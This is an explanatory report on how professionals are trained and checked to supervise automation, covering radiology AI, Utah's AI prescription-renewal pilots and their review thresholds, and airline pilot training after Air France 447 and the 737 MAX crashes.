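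The test has to be large enough to estimate the tool's accuracy precisely. If a tool detects 45 of 50 bleeds, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If 4% of scans show a bleed, the hospital would need about 1,250 scans to find 50 bleeds, and many more to test each scanner or age group separately. A small practice would struggle to collect that many.

Assess-AI can help by combining results from many sites. The service uses a language model to extract findings from anonymised radiology reports and measures how often they agree with the AI's outputs (American College of Radiology, 2026). Each site can compare its figures with national benchmarks for the same task and investigate cases where the AI and the report disagree.

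However, this method treats the radiologist's report as correct. If automation bias leads her to accept a wrong output, her report will match it and nobody will have a reason to investigate. To find such errors, a site could have a radiologist who has not seen the AI output reread the scans from a random sample of cases in which the original report matched that output.

### What boards require and how many have trained

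It is not clear that any licensing or specialty board in the United States or the United Kingdom requires radiologists to show competence with AI, either to qualify or to stay certified. The American Board of Radiology (ABR), which certifies American radiologists, describes a "deliberate approach" of studying AI and consulting experts before considering any changes (*A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI*). *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026) reports that the board hired an IT consulting firm to advise on what AI means for certification. This work seems to be at least partly about how the board itself might use AI, rather than what it should require of candidates.

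In the United Kingdom, *Radiology AI training and assessment* urges the Royal College of Radiologists to take the lead in setting standards for AI education. It argues that trainees need enough teaching and resources before AI assessments are added to their training, because access to AI tools varies by region and few radiologists have experience with AI. This suggests that British trainees did not yet face such assessments when the article appeared.

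Health Imaging's *AI literacy program earns stamp of approval from radiology residents* reports that 96.7% of residents from nine programmes said they had too little exposure to AI during their training. The researchers then gave residents a week-long course with ten 30-minute lectures and a session on an FDA-cleared device. Residents whose programmes joined a study of AI teaching may not be typical, and their answers do not show how many practising radiologists have had any AI training.

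*Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a review, found that training programmes vary widely and rarely include an objective assessment of competence. Even a reliable count of trained radiologists would therefore not show how many can supervise an AI tool well.

### Whether a credential should be compulsory

The main argument for a compulsory credential is that voluntary courses are likely to attract radiologists already interested in AI, while those who most need training may never sign up. Patients seldom choose who reads their scans and cannot tell whether that person understands the AI tool. A requirement would also give hospitals a reason to set aside time for training.

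The study by Finkelstein and colleagues offers some support for training everyone. Residents who said they were already familiar with AI did not score significantly better than the others before the course, nor did they gain less from it. The evidence is weak because the study had only 42 residents, but it is a reason to doubt rules that let professionals judge for themselves whether they know enough, as the RICS standard largely does.

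One objection to certification is that certificates go out of date. RSNA replaced its first course after four and a half years, and radiologists who completed it in the spring of 2022 did so before ChatGPT was released. Individual tools may change even faster. A hospital could require renewal every year or two, but this would take more money and time. At the current member price, one round of the RSNA course for 20 radiologists would cost $11,500 and take up to about 360 hours in total. Most hospitals could afford the fees, but the hours might have to come from time spent reading scans.

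A compulsory certificate could also give false assurance. If it tests only knowledge, managers may still assume that certified radiologists will catch a tool's errors, and so give them less time for each scan or monitor the tool less. When an error gets through, the certificate would make it easier to blame the radiologist, even if she had little chance of noticing it.

The case for making a certificate compulsory is weak as long as certificates mainly test knowledge. A narrower requirement would be easier to defend. Before using a tool on patients, a radiologist could read a set of local scans with that tool's outputs, including some known errors, and repeat the exercise after a major version change. Researchers already use sets that mix correct and incorrect outputs in mammography experiments. The hospital could reuse scans from its acceptance test, since experts would already have established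 the right answers.

This exercise would measure how well a particular radiologist works with a particular tool. It would take longer to prepare than a video course, and its scores might overstate how well radiologists perform in ordinary work. The set would need far more errors than a radiologist normally meets to produce a reliable score, and she would probably be more alert during the test than on a normal day.

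## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah lets several companies use AI to renew prescriptions, and it plans to phase out doctors' checks if the systems perform well. Doctronic runs the first pilot, which the state announced on 6 January 2026. The company's website lets people discuss their symptoms with an AI system and see a doctor by video for $39. In April, most members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. A month later, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) announced its workgroup on AI that operates with little or no supervision.

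The legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. If the regulator of a profession agrees, the Office can suspend particular rules for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions. For these pilots, the regulator is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the state should change its rules.

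### The rules that Utah suspended

Doctronic and the two state bodies signed their contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite its title. As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the Division will not act against it for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. The AI does not receive a licence, and the law on who may prescribe stays the same for everyone else.

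The contract also protects the doctor whose name goes on each renewal. The Division will not discipline her merely for being the named prescriber, provided that she has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. FSMB's policy, by contrast, holds doctors "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI. The Office states in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract's clause. A doctor who reviews a renewal arguably does more than serve as the named prescriber, so the protection may not cover a careless review.

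Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The Office now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure against malpractice involving AI or cover the cost themselves.

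### How the AI handles a request

The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about the condition, whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply.

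The list of eligible drugs had 192 entries when the parties signed. It includes ibuprofen and vitamin D, but also antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners such as apixaban. The Office has since removed butalbital, part of a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician, in person or by video.

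The AI must refer a case to a doctor if the request falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals came from the AI, and a pharmacist can send any of them to one of its doctors.

The AI may have much less information than the patient's own doctor. The Office acknowledged in its memorandum that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. For example, a patient who takes an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since her last prescription, which could make the drug unsuitable. The diagnosis may not reach the AI unless she mentions it.

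The Office considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's health record or offer a video appointment first. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept either option and ask those who refused both for a reason. The Office argued that a requirement would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list evidently still included some drugs for which a missing test result matters, because the Office proposed in the same memorandum to require laboratory results before renewals of two listed drugs, apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

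### From prior review to sampling

The agreement sets out three phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every AI decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses the referred cases every quarter.

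The AI is advisory in phase one and becomes autonomous in phase two. The Office says that a doctor approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the AI. But a protocol is a general rule, so renewals in phases two and three take effect without anyone approving them individually.

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed agreement required 250 patients in total. The Office has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances after 250 prescriptions in that group.

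The new rule is much safer. Under the old rule, if 4% of patients wanted a blood thinner, the first 250 patients would have included only about ten who did, and Doctronic could then have started renewing blood thinners without prior review. The FAQ does not define the groups, but the original list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the classes have advanced. The Office must also approve the move to phase two.

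The agreement sets few requirements for the reviewing doctors. In phase one they must have a Utah licence. Its only provision on training is: "All physicians will be specifically trained in the program if clinical concerns arise." This does not specify any content, hours or test, and it could mean that training starts only after a concern arises.

The reviewers also don't have to be independent of Doctronic. The company's monthly reports must include observations from its "in-house licensed physicians", so the parties clearly expected it to use its own doctors. These doctors may be conscientious, but Doctronic benefits if they find the AI ready for less supervision.

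### What the first results show

In May the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

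Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it excluded the renewals that the first doctor had approved.

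Neither outlet gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, so readers can't tell how precise the 91% is. If there were 100 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, using information that the AI had collected. A doctor who reads a tidy summary may not realise that the patient has left out a recent hospital stay. She may also be inclined to accept a recommendation that she has already seen. The rate therefore measures how often the doctors agreed with the AI, and the AI's accuracy could be higher or lower. The state could test how many errors the reviewers catch by giving them cases with known errors, but its agreement with Doctronic does not require this.

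The state has begun an independent evaluation. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, state officials reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is reasonable for borderline cases, which may have no single right answer, but it is less reassuring about errors that every reviewer misses for the same reason. As of late October, the Office's FAQ included no findings from the independent evaluation.

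About three months into the pilot, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

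Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs where it had been too cautious. Fewer unnecessary referrals would help patients, but after such a change, reviews of the earlier version would be weaker evidence about the system patients use. The agreement does not restart the review count after a software change.

### What 250 reviews can prove

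Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and the doctors recognise every one, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^250

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So at 95% confidence, 250 reviews with no serious errors are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

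If the doctors recognise only 40% of errors, the upper limit on the true error rate rises to about 3%. In phase two, 1,000 reviews that found no errors would lower the limit to 0.3%, assuming the reviewers missed nothing. But the AI is already sending out prescriptions by then, so patients are exposed to the risk while the state collects this evidence.

Sampling in phase three can miss rare errors, as surveyors' dip samples can, and a wrong drug may do harm more quickly than a wrong valuation. If doctors reviewed 50 of 1,000 renewals a month and 1% of renewals had a serious error, about 60% of the monthly samples would contain no serious errors.

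Whether 1.2% would be too high depends on how often doctors make serious errors when they renew prescriptions. The Office believes that busy clinicians often approve renewals with little individual review, but admits that precise national data on this are limited. Without knowing the doctors' error rate, the state can show that doctors usually agree with the AI, but not whether the AI is safer than the usual process.

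### The medical board's call for suspension

The state did not consult Utah's medical board before the pilot began, although the signed agreement provided for sharing results with the board. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) "strongly" recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or have started a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. Without that assessment, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

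The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals, but pointed out that the board's role is advisory. They also criticised 11 of the board's 14 members, who had signed the letter, for acting outside a public meeting.

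This reply is fairly convincing about phase one, but it does not resolve the board's objection to the later phases, when a renewal can reach the pharmacy before any doctor has assessed the patient. The expert review before launch is also hard to evaluate because the state's letter did not include the experts' overall conclusions, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

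The American College of Physicians made a similar argument in a joint letter to the board's chair. A refill request may give a doctor the chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication of the drug, so the college is concerned about any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time. A good questionnaire might catch some of these problems, but neither a questionnaire nor a doctor approving renewals from a queue would measure the patient's blood pressure.

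Daniel Aaron, a law professor and doctor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the pilot had avoided both usual legal checks. In his view, the AI is a medical device under federal law, but the FDA has signalled a hands-off approach, and Utah has waived its own rules on medical practice. He also criticised how Doctronic collects data. He feared that the pilot could harm patients without producing useful evidence, and wanted the state to suspend and redesign it.

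Michelle Mello of Stanford had two other concerns, according to TechTarget. She found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. The Office's proposals on the terms of service respond to the first concern. The Office has also named Mello as one of its health care advisers.

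The board has gained some influence since April. It now has a working group that meets the Office regularly, and the state has asked it to help assess about 40 new proposals. The Office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, but this was a modest concession because the blood thinners stayed on it. The Office proposed that patients taking blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill, receive a first supply of 30 days and see a doctor at about day 90.

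### The case on access and cost

Supporters of the pilot point first to patients who stop taking a drug because they can't get a new prescription in time. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic said that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Office cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and says that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. An AI system can answer within minutes, at night and in several languages.

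Doctronic's AI renewals were also cheap, at $4 each when the pilot began, compared with $39 for one of its video visits. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilot, said health care had become "too complex and expensive for Utah families". Doctors might benefit as well, because they could spend the time saved on routine renewals with sicker patients.

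Supporters often cite estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs the health system $100 billion or more. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost. AI renewals might help with part of that 30%, but will do little for people who forget their pills or stop because of side effects. The Office said in its status update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because Doctronic would measure most of these outcomes only in later phases.

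The comparison with existing practice is a stronger argument. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for either 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth companies also renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. It would be inconsistent to require the AI to have a full health record but not require the same of them.

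But the Office identified a limit to this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember her, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine her. The AI does neither, and it renews drugs for chronic conditions, where changes since the last visit matter most. It is likely to help most when a stable patient has no regular doctor and would otherwise run out of a low-risk drug. The case for using it is much weaker for someone on a blood thinner who could see her own doctor next week.

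### The newer pilots and their thresholds

The state also signed an agreement with Legion Health to let AI renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The pilot excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), and the AI must refer patients who show signs of suicidal thoughts or mania.

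On 5 October 2026 the Office announced three further pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes:

- **August AI** renews non-controlled drugs for adults with stable chronic conditions, after checking for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and risk of suicide.
- **Expect Fitness** uses questionnaires to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and then drafts home exercise plans.
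- **Nolla Health** diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels.

Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's can start a treatment. The patient scans her face with an app and enters her medical history, and the AI scores the acne and chooses among eight topical medicines. Fixed rules, or "hard stops", exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla also excludes patients with weakened immune systems and must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

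HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the patient numbers below for Nolla, and the Office's FAQ gives the required agreement. The last column shows how high the true rate of serious errors could be, at 95% confidence, even if perfect reviewers found none in the first stage.

| Pilot | Prior review | Retrospective review of every case | Later sampling | Required agreement with doctors | Rate not ruled out |
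|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement | 1.2% per group |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% | 1.2% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% | 3.0% |

Nolla's first stage is the shortest and requires the lowest rate of agreement. This is defensible because acne creams are much less dangerous than blood thinners, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But agreement in 95 of 100 cases is weak evidence on its own, because the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%.

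Before it can move to retrospective review, Nolla must also show that its AI has missed no hard stops. If only five of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the system stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 45%. Nolla can test before launch whether the software blocks a patient who reports a pregnancy, but it is harder to test whether every pregnant patient will report it.

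Nolla's arrangements for reviewers are better than Doctronic's. The Office says that two independent Utah-licensed doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and HealthDay reports that a doctor chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval. A serious adverse event would return every prescription to prior review. Neither the FAQ nor HealthDay mentions AI training for the reviewers.

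Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app and about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. A year of both Nolla charges comes to about $660, so Nolla may cost more for someone who needs only one visit and an inexpensive generic cream. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected to AI practising medicine alone, saying that it should meet the same high standards as people and that he did not think it could.

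All five pilots appear to be in prior review or still at the start. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that Doctronic was in phase one. The company's 12-month term ran until late October 2026, and in its FAQ the Office neither announced an extension or a move to phase two nor gave a phase for Legion. Nolla began treating patients on 5 October, in its first stage. August AI also begins with prior review by licensed prescribers, and Expect Fitness with prior review by physical therapists. Both need written approval from regulators before they reduce that review.

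### Licensing an AI system like a clinician

Utah's agreements are temporary, so the state will need a permanent rule if it wants to keep AI prescribing. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for licensing AI tools, according to TechTarget. He says they increasingly work like clinicians, and that medicine needs common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. He points out that standards for doctors arose to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners.

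Utah is considering a similar model, which it described to the medical board as one of several long-term hypotheses. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would enforce the rules afterwards. The alternatives include having AI work with a doctor who oversees it, requiring evidence from structured clinical trials, and monitoring each system throughout its use.

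Under a licensing system, the regulator could suspend the licence of an AI that performed badly. Licensing could also replace separately negotiated contracts with one public standard, so that a company could not bargain for an easier threshold. And if the AI held the licence, the state would have less reason to put a doctor's name on prescriptions she had never seen.

The three phases already resemble a medical residency, in which trainees gradually work with less supervision. But Doctronic employs the doctors who review its AI, whereas trainees do not employ their assessors. A credible digital residency would need independent assessors who know how the system tends to fail.

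A licence would also have to account for differences between software and doctors. A company can change its model overnight, so a licence would have to cover a particular version and require new tests after major changes. One fault can affect every patient who uses the system before anyone notices, while a doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients. These differences favour strict monitoring after the licence is granted, but they do not rule out licensing.

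In June, the AMA's delegates considered a ban on licensing AI but chose to study the question instead. Bressman's proposal is sensible as a goal, but Utah does not yet have the evidence to set a pass mark. It would need to know how often AI and doctors each make serious errors on comparable requests, which Doctronic's agreement rates do not measure.

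## How pilots are trained to supervise automation

The autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey while two pilots monitor it. The pilots choose the height, speed and route, but the autopilot is autonomous because its control movements take effect without a pilot approving each one. Both pilots must regularly prove in a simulator that they can take over when something fails. These rules are much stricter than Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which doesn't require the reviewing doctors to show that they can catch the AI's errors.

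### A qualification for each type of aircraft

To fly an airliner, a pilot needs a type rating as well as a commercial licence. The rating covers one type of aircraft or a group of closely related variants. In the course for the rating, she learns how the aircraft's systems work and how they fail. The course ends with a skill test, usually in a full-flight simulator, which is a moving replica of the cockpit.

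In the European Union, a type rating for an airliner lasts one year, and the pilot must pass a proficiency check to extend it. Airlines must also train and check their pilots themselves. The traditional programme under EU rules looks like this:

| Requirement | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence proficiency check | Every 12 months | Engine failure on take-off, other system failures, emergency procedures, approaches and landings |
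| Airline's own proficiency check | Every 6 months | Normal, abnormal and emergency procedures, flown as a crew |
| Line check | Every 12 months | Performance on an ordinary flight |
| Simulator training | Every 12 months | All major system failures over a three-year cycle |
| Recent experience | Within the previous 90 days | Three take-offs and landings |

The American rules for captains are similar. They traditionally require a full check every year, with either another check or a simulator course in between.

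In a typical exercise, the examiner makes an engine fail when the aircraft is already going too fast to stop on the runway. The pilot has to keep the aircraft straight, climb away at the right speed and work through the emergency procedure with her colleague. The examiner judges the pilot's flying against numerical limits, which with one engine out are generally 100 feet from the correct height, 10 degrees from the correct heading, and 5 knots below or 10 knots above the correct speed.

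A pilot who fails one section of the licence check must retake that section, and one who fails several must retake the whole check. If she has not passed by the time her rating for an aircraft type expires, she may not fly that type until she does. She keeps her licence and any other ratings, but an airline pilot with only one type rating cannot do her job until she passes. None of the rules for surveyors, lawyers or doctors bars a professional from using an AI tool because she failed a test on it. RICS gives its members three years to complete their one compulsory hour on AI, data and technology. An EU airline pilot would normally pass six of her airline's checks in that time.

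Simulators are valuable because serious failures are rare. Suppose a particular failure occurs once in 20,000 flying hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet it about once in 25 years, too rarely to learn to handle it from experience. In a simulator she can practise it every three years, and nobody is hurt if she crashes.

One weakness of these checks is that pilots can often guess what is coming. EU rules also let airlines adopt evidence-based training, which assesses general competencies, such as communication and manual control, in more varied scenarios. This should better prepare pilots for failures they have not rehearsed.

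### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

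The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over. They noticed the loss of reliable speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that failure. Crews can usually keep an aircraft safe without knowing its speed by setting a suitable nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft was outside its safe limits. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The last recorded rate of descent was almost 11,000 feet a minute.

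French investigators found that the co-pilots had never practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Yet their training had met the legal requirements. Their theoretical training also misleadingly associated the shaking they felt, called buffet, with flying too fast as well as with a stall. An A330 shakes this way only as it approaches a stall.

The investigators also found problems beyond these two pilots' training. No cockpit display clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could go silent while the aircraft was still stalled. Guidance bars on the pilots' screens disappeared and reappeared, and may have made the pilots think they were doing the right thing. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but nobody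 had identified the pattern and corrected it.

The investigators recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require pilots to regularly practice recovering from stalls manually, including at high altitude. They also asked European and American regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air. Airbus had already recommended simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

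Regulators later required much of this practice. Since March 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise recovering from a full stall and flying manually without reliable airspeed readings, under a rule that also followed a 2009 crash near Buffalo. Since December 2019, people training for an EU airline career have had to take a course in preventing and recovering from upsets, such as stalls, with at least three hours in a real aeroplane.

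The crash of Air France 447 is strong evidence that a pilot can satisfy every training rule and still be unprepared for a known failure. It is weaker evidence that more practice would have saved the aircraft. Practice might have helped the pilots recognise the stall, but they would still have had to interpret an intermittent warning.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes involved a system that pilots had not learned about. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

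Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. American regulators allowed pilots of the previous 737 model to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about how MCAS worked. Those regulators were responsible for training requirements.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The evening before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They did not know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric power that moved the stabiliser and landed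 safely.

The earlier crew's success suggests that the existing emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser could work even if pilots did not know the cause. But Indonesian investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong. Pilots faced several alerts at once, and the lack of information about MCAS made it harder for them to understand what was happening. The investigators also found weaknesses in the accident crew's manual flying and use of checklists, which had already appeared in training but had not been corrected.

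After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, therefore had more information than the Lion Air pilots. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser but struggled to move it with a hand wheel at high speed. They then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and the faulty sensor data. French and American investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

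Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time they indicated that the nose was too high, and could not overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Before returning to the aircraft, MAX pilots also had to complete simulator training that included practice with MCAS and with moving the stabiliser by hand.

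The redesign probably reduced the danger more than the extra training could have, because it made an unwanted activation less likely and easier to survive. Pilots still needed the training in case the new safeguards failed. The quality of the original training requirements depended on the information Boeing gave regulators. A surveyor or doctor who relies on a supplier's description of an AI tool has the same problem, and has far less power than a regulator to investigate.

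### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested the common worry that pilots who rely on automation forget how to fly by hand. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

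The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with cognitive tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

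This is compatible with the findings on Air France 447. The co-pilots there faced a high-altitude stall they had never practised, and much of their difficulty was in recognising what was wrong. Casner and colleagues studied only 16 pilots and did not follow them over time, so the study can't show that automation caused the pilots' difficulties. Some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map.

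The results still suggest that practice should include the mental work of flying as well as hand-flying. Since 2013, American regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable. This helps pilots keep their manual skills, but a pilot who flies by hand with the map display on gets little practice at working out where she is. The distinction matters even more in professions where nearly all the work is cognitive, and researchers have studied whether clinicians lose skills in a similar way.

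### Levels of AI in aviation

Conventional autopilots follow rules that engineers wrote. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, is now preparing rules for systems that learn from data. EASA set out three main levels of AI in a non-binding concept paper in March 2024, and divided each into two:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
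| 1A: augmentation | Helps the user to gather or understand information | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps the user to choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A: cooperation | Can choose and carry out actions under the user's direction | Oversees the system, can override it at any time and remains accountable |
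| 2B: collaboration | As at 2A, but can also argue for an outcome it prefers | As at 2A, while working with the system on shared decisions |
| 3A: advanced automation | Makes decisions and acts on them | Monitors remotely and acts as a safeguard |
| 3B: advanced automation | Makes decisions and acts on them without supervision | Has no part in the operation |

EASA (2026) has also described a level 0, for AI that processes information without influencing decisions or interacting directly with a user.

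Level 1 systems are advisory and level 3 systems are autonomous. A level 2 system may suggest a new route for the pilot to accept, or change the route itself and let her reverse it. EASA considers the pilot accountable in both cases. This is reasonable if she has time to notice and reverse a bad change, but her power to override does little good if she notices too late.

The concept paper predicts that people will more often accept wrong outputs as systems move from level 1B to level 2B. It also warns of errors in dividing up the work, such as when a pilot may think the AI is checking the fuel but that task is hers. If an airline replaces one member of a crew with AI, EASA expects the airline to review its procedures so that cross-checking stays at least as effective as with two people.

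The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This is hard to reconcile with level 2, at which AI can already make some decisions. The association has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but its objection also has a practical basis, because a pilot can't properly supervise a decision she doesn't understand. But conventional automation already controls the aircraft for long periods, so it would be odd to prohibit every automatic action just because the system uses AI.

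### Training in the proposed rules

The concept paper asks developers to state the training and skills they assume users have, which would at least let a regulator see an assumption like Boeing's. It also asks them to identify any new skills users need, assess the risk of deskilling and address it through training. Organisations should then adapt their courses, and those operating the systems should ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI.

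The training should reach instructors, examiners, inspectors and senior managers as well as pilots. Suggested topics include basic AI concepts, the system's capabilities, human factors, ethics and security. EASA also wants training specific to the device or working environment, but the concept paper doesn't specify training hours or a passing score for pilots. Its guidance is much less exact than the existing simulator checks, perhaps because regulators have little experience of such systems in flight.

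EASA published its first proposed AI regulations on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for level 1 and level 2 systems on matters such as testing, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had not published that proposal as of September.

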